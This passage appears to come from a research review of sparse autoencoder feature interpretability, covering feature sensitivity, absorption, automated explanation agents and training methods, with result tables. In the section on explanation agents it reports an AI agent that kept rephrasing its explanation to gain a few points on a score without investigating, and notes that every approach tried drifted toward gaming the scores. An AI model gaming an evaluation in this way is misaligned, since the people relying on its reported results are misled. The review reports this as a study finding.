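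The results therefore describe fairly common features that need only a few words of context, which make up about a fifth of the features checked in the widest SAEs. A feature for the tone of a whole article would probably be excluded, as would the rare features that a corpus search is most likely to miss. The excluded features might be less sensitive than the rest, but short texts can't show whether they have gaps or just need more context.

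### Interpretable features with low sensitivity

Tian and colleagues looked most closely at one SAE with a million features, about 107 of which are active on an average token. They sampled 10,000 of its features at random, and 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

They compared these scores with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well an explanation predicts where the feature activates. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less and eight at zero.

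With only ten texts per feature, some low scores will be due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the texts were independent, about 44 would score 0.5 or less. Chance is much less likely to explain the 23 lowest scores, because even a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tests. So some features with a clear apparent meaning miss most similar text, though they are a small minority of those that passed the filters.

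Sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24) and hardly at all with how often a feature fires (−0.06). Most features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores seemed interpretable on inspection, so Tian and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that such scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the explaining and scoring. A different set-up could therefore change which features count as interpretable, which would change the figure of 82.

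### Width and type of SAE

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, it was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the share of failed texts roughly doubled. Among SAEs of the same width, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% threshold and when they weighted the features so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies.

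They also tested 112 smaller SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Wider SAEs again had lower average sensitivity, including among Matryoshka SAEs, a type designed to avoid problems that come with scaling. The appendix gives the averages before and after the 90% filter.

| SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, before | Gemma 2 2B, after | Pythia-160M, before | Pythia-160M, after |
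|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, 4,000 features | 0.918 | 0.984 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| All types, 16,000 features | 0.875 | 0.982 | 0.569 | 0.981 |
| BatchTopK, 65,000 | 0.814 | 0.980 | 0.850 | 0.987 |
| Gated, 65,000 | 0.826 | 0.978 | 0.786 | 0.978 |
| JumpReLU, 65,000 | 0.834 | 0.979 | 0.869 | 0.985 |
| Matryoshka, 65,000 | 0.776 | 0.979 | 0.817 | 0.986 |
| P-anneal, 65,000 | 0.893 | 0.986 | 0.838 | 0.985 |
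| ReLU, 65,000 | 0.848 | 0.983 | 0.834 | 0.984 |
| TopK, 65,000 | 0.820 | 0.979 | 0.845 | 0.987 |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the SAE types. The main text reports that ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B, but in the appendix they have the second-highest average of the seven types, both before and after the filter. The appendix labels the figures sensitivity, but they may instead be the share of the original excerpts that still activate the feature after shortening. The filter keeps only features with a share of at least 90%, which would explain why every average after filtering is close to 0.98. The decline with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs is better supported.

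### Checking the generated texts

A text that fails to activate a feature is evidence of a gap only if it resembles the passages that do activate it. To check the resemblance, Tian and colleagues asked annotators to compare 102 texts with activating excerpts, without telling them where each text came from. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the excerpts, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the 24 real activating texts as indistinguishable, and all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

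This is good evidence that most failures did not come from obviously unsuitable writing. The two percentages are less precise than they look, because with so few texts the results would also fit a true difference of 20 points. At least one annotator was also an author of the paper. More importantly, if a feature depends on a detail that readers overlook, they may rate a text without that detail as indistinguishable.

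Copying would cause the opposite error, because a text that repeats an excerpt will usually activate the feature and so raise its measured sensitivity. Tian and colleagues therefore measured the longest run of tokens that two texts share, counting only runs that end at an activating token.

| Texts compared | Share at least 2 tokens | Share at least 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two real excerpts | 18.0% | 3.7% |
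| A generated text and a real excerpt | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

The generator copied short phrases but rarely longer passages. Its texts resembled each other more than the real excerpts did, so ten of them test a feature less thoroughly than ten independent passages would. The measure also can't show whether the generator covered every situation where the feature should fire, since differently worded texts can still describe the same typical case.

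The generated texts also tended to reach the trigger too early. The real excerpts usually had ten tokens before the activating token, but about 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer before the token GPT-4.1-mini marked as the trigger. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts with longer openings. Tian and colleagues think early triggers may explain three of the eight cases in which an interpretable feature had zero sensitivity. Requiring at least ten tokens before the trigger would remove this problem.

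### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies gaps that result from how SAEs learn. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Another feature fires on "short" instead, and its decoder direction includes a small component for "starts with S". Setting this second feature to zero made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but removing the "starts with S" component first left no significant effect. The "short" feature had thus taken over the general feature's role for this word.

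The penalty that keeps few features active is lower under this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. With one feature for each, rebuilding the word "short" takes two activations of 1, a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of √2, or about 1.41, gives the same reconstruction. The total for other words beginning with S doesn't change, so the SAE lowers its penalty by switching off the general feature on "short".

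Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial dataset with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned a general feature that did not activate when the specific one was present.

A generator that imitates the S feature's excerpts could easily write a sentence with "short", which would fit the visible pattern but leave the feature at zero. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Sensitivity was lowest under the same two conditions, which suggests that absorption contributes to the gaps. But Tian and colleagues did not check whether other features had activated instead on their failed texts. Chanin and colleagues' measure of absorption also requires a known concept and a classifier trained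 to recognize it, so it is hard to apply to thousands of unexplained features.

Absorption probably doesn't explain most misses, even for first letters. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 36 SAEs and matched each letter with the smallest feature that covered most of its tokens. Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens these features missed. Many of the others were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". The model itself encodes the first letter of these words only weakly, so the SAE has little information about it.

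They also question whether a specific feature sits neatly inside a general one. In one SAE, the feature for S missed 682 test tokens that begin with S, and a single other feature had absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "isStatic", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with S. Words such as "stasis" fit both features, and the SAE uses the "st" feature for them.

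### Competition for a place among the active features

TopK SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero, so a feature can drop out because others score slightly higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by paraphrasing texts. In SAEs for GPT-2, the features closest to the cutoff disappeared after paraphrasing in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. One feature that barely made the top 128 fell to rank 155.

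Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, while SAE width made little difference. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity rose with the number of active features and fell with width.

Tian and colleagues' results are the better guide to whether a feature activates somewhere in a passage, because a feature in their study could activate at any token. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a text and applied the SAE once to the result, so a feature could activate only once per text. The average is also an unusual input for their SAEs, which were trained mainly on the states of individual tokens. The features they call rare are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is frequent for a dictionary feature.

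A feature in a TopK SAE can miss a token by a wide margin, rather than narrowly losing to other features. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a more specific feature fired but the letter's feature did not. With k at 80 or more, the letter's feature had a median rank between 500 and 2,900, far below the cutoff.

### Conditions that readers overlook

A feature may also respond to something narrower than its excerpts suggest. Curly braces make a single trigger word such as "forever" easy to spot, but other conditions can be less obvious. Many of the letter features that Zhang and colleagues studied respond to a letter near the start of a token, even if it isn't first. The feature for B, for instance, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox".

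Features that seem to represent reasoning can pose the same problem. Ma and Liang found that a few inserted tokens could activate many of them, but they don't rule out features that respond to both such a cue and the reasoning. If a feature needs both, generated text that reproduces the reasoning without the cue won't activate it, and a reader will see nothing wrong with the text.

A feature with a low score may still respond consistently to its actual trigger. In that case, the score is low because the test sentences were based on a wrong idea of what the excerpts have in common. Leaving out the written explanation doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the generator still has to infer the trigger from 15 excerpts.

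### Interpretability scores without explanations

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, ICLR 2026) also leaves out the explanation, but uses only corpus passages. In its main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model reads five 32-token passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The score is how often the reader picks out the fifth. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

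For 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, people succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of activations. One third of the features scored above 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated closely with people's (0.84), so a language model can run the test on far more features than people could. A variant that takes less compute checks whether activating passages are close together under a small text-embedding model. Its scores correlated less well with people's (0.48).

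Intruder detection measures whether the passages that activate a feature have something noticeable in common, so a feature can get a perfect score even if it fails to activate on many passages that contain its concept. The earlier example feature, with a precision of 95% and a sensitivity of 19%, would do very well because a random intruder would almost never contain its concept.

In the paper, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell activating passages from non-activating ones. By that standard, Tian and colleagues' human check counts against the features it covered, because the annotators could not distinguish most of the failed texts from real activating ones, although every one of these features had a high automated interpretability score. Using failed generated texts as the intruders would combine the two methods. If readers could pick them out, comparing them with the real examples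 might reveal what the generator had missed. If readers could only guess, the feature would depend on something they can't see in the text.

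## Feeding activations back to the explainer

A language model can use the activations on its test sentences to improve its explanation of a feature. Bills and colleagues tried a single revision in 2023, and two later systems rely much more on this feedback. SAGE tests and revises explanations of one feature at a time, while SAEExplainer uses activations to train a model that can explain features it wasn't trained on. With both systems, sentences written from the explanation are more likely to activate the feature strongly. But an explanation that names only the feature's strongest triggers can have the same effect.

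### An agent that revises its explanations

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, assign four roles to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The explainer reads the ten corpus passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. Its instructions require at least one claim about what should not activate the feature. The designer writes a test text for each explanation, and the analyzer reads the activations that the text produces in the subject model. The reviewer then chooses one of four responses:

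- Accept the explanation if the text activates the feature as strongly as predicted.
- Reject it if repeated tests fail.
- Refine it if the activations match only partly, and test the new version.
- Keep it for now if the activations contradict it, and write a different test to find out why.

The loop ends when SAGE has accepted or rejected every explanation, or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. The reviewer can request further tests before it combines the accepted explanations. If SAGE accepts two unrelated explanations, the final explanation includes both.

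For one feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, an open model, testing led to a narrower explanation. Without tests, GPT-5's explanation was that the feature fires on English negative contractions with "n't", which would include "won't" and "don't". SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and the activation was zero both times. Its final explanation limits the feature to the ending of "can't" and adds that punctuation and line breaks make little difference. The top corpus passages could not have ruled out "won't", because a search for them returns only text that activates the feature.

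SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" on a Gemma 2 2B feature that responds to locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The feature did not fire, so the final explanation excludes everyday uses of "lock".

Some of SAGE's explanations are little more than a record of the tests. One names "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as triggers and excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". It may be accurate for these six words, but it gives a reader little help in predicting which other words activate the feature.

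### Generative accuracy

Han and colleagues compare explanations by having a language model write new sentences from each one. A sentence succeeds if the feature's highest activation on it exceeds half of its maximum across the ten corpus passages, which is stricter than counting every sentence that activates the feature at all. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences that succeed.

The baseline is an explanation that GPT-5 writes in a single pass with Neuronpedia's method.

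| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B, single pass | GPT-OSS-20B, SAGE | Qwen3-4B, single pass | Qwen3-4B, SAGE | Gemma 2 2B, single pass | Gemma 2 2B, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

SAGE scored higher in all twelve cases, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.30. Each case covers only ten features, so one feature going from complete failure to complete success changes that case's score by 0.1. The overall advantage is therefore better supported than any difference between layers.

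Generative accuracy also closely resembles SAGE's own loop, which keeps explanations whose test texts activate the feature. Han and colleagues' second measure, predictive accuracy, is more independent. It scores explanations by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did, on corpus passages that were not used to write them. SAGE's advantage was smaller on this measure. It averaged 0.71 and the baseline 0.64, and the two tied in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B.

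It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from revision. SAGE makes many more calls to GPT-5 than the baseline. A system that wrote several explanations, tested each one and returned the best without revising any might have achieved some of the same improvement, but Han and colleagues did not compare SAGE with one.

A similar agent did not improve scores based on corpus passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, built it with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent could test an explanation on text that should or should not activate the feature, on matched pairs, and on text designed to prove the explanation wrong. On 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, its explanations averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a score based on text embeddings, compared with 83.8% for EleutherAI's single-pass system.

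These results don't contradict SAGE's, because the agent used a weaker model and Parkhamchuk and Payne did not measure generative accuracy. They show how an agent can pursue a score at the expense of the explanation. In one run, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain 2% on the score without investigating further. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that every approach they tried drifted toward gaming the scores.

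Their agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, explaining a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost roughly $50,000 to $220,000.

### Training on activations

*SAEExplainer* avoids running such a loop for every feature. Its trained model writes an explanation from the feature's decoder direction alone, without corpus passages or test sentences. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the decoder direction v is added to the hidden state h at that position after the model's second layer:

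h ← h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

The factor in front of v gives the added vector the same norm as h. The explainer starts as the instruction-tuned version of the subject model, so v and h have the same number of entries.

Since a feature's decoder direction may not match what activates it, the model has to learn how the two are related, and it does so in several steps:

1. **Supervised training.** The model learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o mini wrote, for 10,000 to 40,000 features.
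2. **Candidate explanations.** It writes six different explanations for each of 5,000 or 10,000 other features.
3. **Texts.** A generator writes four texts of 15 to 30 words from each explanation.
4. **Scores.** The subject model processes all 24 texts. An explanation's score is the highest activation on any token in its four texts.
5. **Preference pairs.** The explanation with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the best of those that scored at least 15% lower.
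6. **Preference optimization.** The model learns to favour the preferred explanations over the rejected ones.

The method skips a feature if its best explanation scores below the threshold set for its layer, or if the best and worst scores differ by less than 10% of the best. If they differ by 10% to 15%, the worst explanation becomes the rejected one.

Suppose the six scores are 40, 37, 33, 20, 5 and 0. The preferred explanation is the one with 40. The limit for a rejected explanation is 34, and the researchers wanted difficult comparisons, so the method picks the one with 33 as the rejected explanation rather than the one with 0. An explanation that scores 33 clearly does lead to activating text, although the researchers describe the rejected explanations as plausible ones that don't activate the feature. It may be as good as the preferred one, since a different set of four sentences could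 easily have reversed the order.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

−log s(β · [log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the preferred explanation and y₂ the rejected one. π(y) is the probability that the model gives explanation y, π₀(y) is that probability before this round of training, and s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.386. With the first round's β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

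In the second round, the improved model writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and steps 3 to 6 repeat with β set to 0.15. For the smaller models, each stage of training takes about an hour on one GPU, and each set of pairs takes another three to four hours to build.

After supervised training, the explanation for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B was about naval ships and their specifications, and its generative accuracy was 0. After the first round of DPO, the explanation mentioned shipbuilding, naval history and the fates of ships, and its accuracy rose to 0.8. After the second, it was about the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancellations, and its accuracy rose to 1.

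### Results by model and layer

The tests used 300 features per layer not seen in training. The researchers measured generative accuracy with ten sentences per explanation and the maximum activation listed on Neuronpedia. The baselines included the default explanations and others written by GPT-5 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model.

| Subject model and layer | Default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
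|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.03% | 40.00% | 38.87% | 46.13% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.77% | 49.43% | 49.33% | 54.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.93% | 55.67% | 54.47% | 58.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.87% | 49.67% | 46.70% | 52.33% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.63% | 44.37% | 35.27% | 53.63% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.17% | 18.80% | 18.60% | 26.63% |

SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in every layer. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy was more than double that of the default explanations, although it was first trained to imitate explanations of that kind. It must therefore have learned something from the activations beyond what it learned by imitation.

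Its lead over the best baseline is smaller, especially on Llama. For layer 15, *SAEExplainer* reports a significant advantage of 5.9 points over GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 9.7. That calculation uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5%, but the main results list 54.47%, which would reduce the advantage to 3.9 points. Claude scored higher than GPT-5, and the paper reports no significance test against Claude.

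The evaluation also used the pass-or-fail Input Score and the average activation on sentences unrelated to the explanation. Another measure, the Output Score, tests whether the explanation matches the feature's effect on the subject model's writing. A judge sees three sets of texts that the model wrote, one with the feature amplified and two with random features amplified, and has to pick the set that matches the explanation. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. SAEExplainer did not have the best score in four cases.

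| Measure | Subject model and layer | SAEExplainer | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input Score | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 84.33% | 86.33% |
| Output Score | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 38.33% | 40.00% |
| Activation on unrelated text (lower is better) | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Activation on unrelated text (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

These deficits and some of the leads are small. On the Input Score, SAEExplainer leads by one feature out of 300 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and in layer 25 of Llama. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, no method's Output Score was far above chance.

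Across five layers of Gemma 2 9B, all three main measures were highest in layer 12 and dropped in layer 20. In the last two layers tested, the Input Score stayed above 80% while the Output Score kept falling. This may be because the training rewards explanations only for describing what activates a feature, not what the feature makes the model write.

### The Dart example

One of the paper's examples is a feature in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's default explanation of the feature is about coding syntax and web development. A sentence written from that explanation, about a button in an HTML template, had an activation of 0. SAEExplainer linked the feature to Dart, a programming language used with the Flutter app framework, and a sentence written from this second explanation had an activation of 135.54, 68% above the listed corpus maximum of 80.589.

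The sentence is about a comment in a Flutter file. It contains the file name "foundation.dart", the library name "dart:core", and the programming terms "Zone", "async" and "Future", all of which also appear in the explanation. Few ordinary sentences would combine so many of them. This combination activates the feature very strongly, but the result doesn't show which terms are necessary or whether a plain mention of Dart would be enough.

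A larger corpus sample might also include stronger examples, which makes exceeding the corpus maximum less remarkable. Neuronpedia's page for the feature says its examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. In another case from the same paper, a sentence listing film titles with the word "Hates" reached 12.44, more than four times the listed maximum of 2.969. Such low maximums also make generative accuracy easier to achieve, since a sentence written for that feature would need an activation of only about 1.5 to succeed.

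The page gives some reason to doubt that the feature is only about Dart. The feature fires on 0.306% of tokens, or about 9,600 in the sample. If it fired only on Dart code and text about Dart, these would have to make up at least 0.306% of the Pile, which seems high for a single programming language. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their explanations from corpus passages, and both mentioned typed code in the style of Swift, another language.

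Dart does seem to be part of the correct explanation. "Dart" is among the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, which probably helped SAEExplainer identify it. But the feature may respond to several kinds of typed code and most strongly to Dart. If so, the new explanation names a strong trigger that the others missed but leaves out much of what activates the feature. The published comparison doesn't test this possibility, because it compares the Dart explanation only with the vague default one. Sentences about Swift would be a better test.

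### Problems with rewarding the maximum

The scoring rule could encourage such narrow explanations. It takes the highest activation from four texts, so three complete failures don't matter. Suppose two explanations of the same feature lead to texts with these activations:

| Explanation | Activations on its four texts | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 36, 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 9 |

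SAEExplainer would rank B above A even though A is far more reliable, and A could become the rejected explanation because its score is more than 15% lower. The rule also never uses text outside the explanation, so it can't penalize an explanation for leaving out other triggers. A list of the strongest trigger words could therefore score very well, much as a direct search can raise its score by inserting such words.

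Generative accuracy partly addresses this objection because it counts all ten sentences. If the corpus maximum were 40, A would score 100% and B 25%. SAEExplainer's higher score on this measure therefore suggests that the training did not generally produce explanations like B. But a short list of reliable trigger words would also score 100%, no matter how much it left out.

Activation on unrelated text doesn't show what the explanation leaves out either. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the average activation was 28.72 on sentences meant to activate the feature and 0.47 on the others. The prompt requires the other sentences to be completely unrelated to the explanation, and a dictionary feature is inactive on most text. The prompt also requires the activating sentences to use the explanation's words, which favours explanations that list trigger words. Sentences about Swift could expose a problem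 with the Dart explanation, but a generator asked for something completely unrelated is more likely to write about the weather or a garden.

The Output Score is more informative, since a list of trigger words may not describe what the feature makes the model write. SAEExplainer had the highest Output Score in five of the six layers, which suggests that its explanations usually capture more than an arbitrary trigger. But a further experiment, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, supports the objection. As the number of candidate explanations per feature increased from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose and the Output Score fell. The researchers concluded that optimizing strictly for maximum activation makes explanations capture less of a feature's broader meaning.

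Human judgments are better evidence about false positives. Three people each read explanations of 50 features and, for each feature, chose between a strongly activating text and a similar text with zero activation.

| Explanations | Correct choices out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Default | 31.00 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |

Guessing would score 25. SAEExplainer's explanations were clearly better than the default ones at ruling out similar text, though its lead over Claude is small for a test of this size. The activating texts were all strong examples, so an explanation that covered only the strongest triggers would still score well. Testing on passages with weaker activations, like those that revealed "Buffy" as a trigger of the buffer feature, would make it easier to detect explanations that are too narrow.

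In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept and asked them to find the matching feature in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers scored each text by the average of its three highest token activations, which they consider more stable than the maximum. They also included texts that could easily be mistaken for examples of the concept, such as English text about Portuguese when the feature should respond to text in Portuguese. The agents often misinterpreted their measurements. SAGE carries the same risk, since it also relies on a language model to interpret activations.

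In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) test each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. They rank the explanations on seven measures, so one very high activation can't decide the result. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence that revision helps, because up to four revised explanations were ranked against a single original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time.

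## Counterfactual edits and near misses

Researchers need matched texts, like those of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, because activating text alone can't confirm an explanation. A sentence about a dog fits the explanations "dogs", "pets", "animals" and "nouns". If it activates the feature, the result is consistent with all four, and a hundred more sentences about dogs wouldn't show which is right. The researcher needs text that fits some of the explanations but not others. A counterfactual text can do this by changing one property of a passage and keeping the rest the same. So can a near miss, also called a hard negative, which resembles the activating passages but doesn't activate the feature.

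### Pairs that differ in one property

The table below is an invented example. A feature fires on "dog" in "The dog sat by the door", and five explanations predict whether it will also fire on whatever replaces "the dog".

| Sentence | The word "dog" | Dogs | Pets | Animals | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog sat by the door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The poodle sat by the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
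| The cat sat by the door | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The wolf sat by the door | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The suitcase sat by the door | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| It sat by the door | No | No | No | No | No |

If the feature fires on "cat", it can't be specific to dogs. If it fires on "dog", "poodle" and "wolf" but not on "cat", none of the five explanations is right, and "canines" becomes a candidate.

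Comparing pairs also takes fewer sentences than comparing two unrelated sets, because the shared context tends to affect both activations in a pair the same way. Suppose a feature's activation has a standard deviation of 4 across sentences, and changing the property lowers it by 2 on average. With ten unrelated sentences of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.8, so a drop of 2 could easily be chance. With ten pairs whose activations have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.57, and the same drop is unlikely to be chance.

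The edit has to come at or before the token where the feature fires, because it can't affect activations at earlier tokens. If a feature fires on "her" in "her hair", replacing "hair" with "coat" leaves that activation unchanged. To test whether the feature fires because "hair" is likely to come next, the researcher would have to change the words before "her" that make "hair" likely.

The simplest edit is to swap a single word. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) did this with a sentiment classifier, using lists of words that correlate positively or negatively with an internal feature. Replacing a positive word in a sentence with its negative counterpart changed the classifier's label 73.1% of the time. The same swap would also test the feature's activation, which this result doesn't measure. Single-word swaps don't work for properties that extend over a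 whole passage, such as sarcasm.

Image researchers have similar methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a photograph whose label from a classifier changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" after an edit. The edit made a watermark more opaque but did not change the smile, which suggests that the classifier may have relied on the watermark. The study recommends changing only one concept per edit and making several different edits of each image to find everything the classifier uses.

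### Removing a property and adding it

Removing a property from a text tests a different part of an explanation than adding it does. For example, the *FADE* feature for "under someone's belt" has the overly broad explanation "belt". Removing that word from "She already had ten marathons under her belt" would presumably turn the feature off, so the explanation would pass. It would fail only if the researcher added the word to a sentence about clothes.

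*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also tested features in both directions. It is an earlier version of the study that activated supposed reasoning features with a few inserted tokens. A language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate a feature, and paraphrases meant to turn the feature off without changing the meaning. The researchers checked each text by measuring the feature's activation.

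If a text without reasoning activates the feature, the feature doesn't require reasoning. If a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning turns the feature off, reasoning alone isn't enough to activate it. Like prompts found by search, these exceptions don't show how the feature usually behaves on ordinary text.

### Near misses from a corpus

EleutherAI considers random passages a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. For example, the feature described earlier fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If one passage in 1,000 contains "stop", a test with 50 activating and 50 random passages would usually have no "stop" among the random ones. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would then score 100%, the same as the correct explanation. If all 50 negatives instead contained "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop", the broad explanation would get them all wrong and score 50%, while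 the correct explanation would still score 100%.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select negatives by similarity for this reason. They report that these close negatives falsify explanations more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods. In their view, automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings.

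Researchers commonly measure similarity by converting each sentence into a vector with a text-embedding model, then look for inactive sentences whose vectors are close to those of activating ones. But sentences with close vectors usually share a subject, which may not be the property in question. For example, the closest inactive sentence to "Don't stop the music" might be "Keep the music playing". It would be a good test of the explanation "music", but testing "the word 'stop'" would require searching for inactive sentences that contain that word.

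Ma and colleagues also replace the usual single description with a structured explanation made of components, and refine it step by step with a tree-based method. They report that both changes improve the explanations. Components make near misses easier to choose for a feature with several meanings. The buffer feature, for instance, could have one component for things that separate or protect and another for "Buffy". A sentence about a different television series would be a near miss for the second component but would not test the first.

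A generator can also produce near misses. It can change part of a passage and keep the rest almost the same, whereas two corpus passages usually differ in many ways. It can also write combinations that are rare in the corpus. But it may never produce "bus stop", which a search of the corpus would find.

EleutherAI suggests passages that activate "neighbour" features as another source of near misses. These could be especially useful when two features divide a concept between them, as with the two mathematics features that Kim and colleagues describe. A researcher could also have a generator edit a corpus passage that activates the feature, which keeps most of the natural wording.

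### Rewriting a document to remove one feature

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested feature descriptions with edits on a large scale. They built detectors of AI-written text from dictionary features of Gemma 2 2B. Each detector computes a score

score = b + Σ wᵢ · hᵢ

where hᵢ is the highest activation of feature i in the document, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. A higher score means that the text is more likely to be AI-written.

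Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote a description of each feature from ten documents. The same model then used the description to guess how strongly the feature fired in 50 documents. The description's score was the rank correlation between the guesses and the real strengths.

The editing test used 1,000 documents from a mixed collection of general text and 1,000 peer reviews of research papers. People wrote half of each set and AI models wrote the other half. From each document, the researchers sampled up to 50 active features that the detector used. Gemini then rewrote the document separately for each feature, using a prompt that contained a summary of the feature, keywords and a longer description. The prompt instructed Gemini to remove the feature entirely, change as little else as possible, preserve the meaning, length, tone, topic and every other stylistic feature, and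 introduce no new quirks.

The table shows how much the activations changed, as a multiple of each feature's mean activation in the training texts. "Other" is the average for all other active features. The last two columns are for detectors limited to features with a description score above 0.7.

| Text | Source of the features | Target, all | Other, all | Target, above 0.7 | Other, above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
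| General | Original SAEs | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| General | Retrained SAEs | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| General | Retrained model and SAEs | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Peer reviews | Original SAEs | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Peer reviews | Retrained SAEs | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
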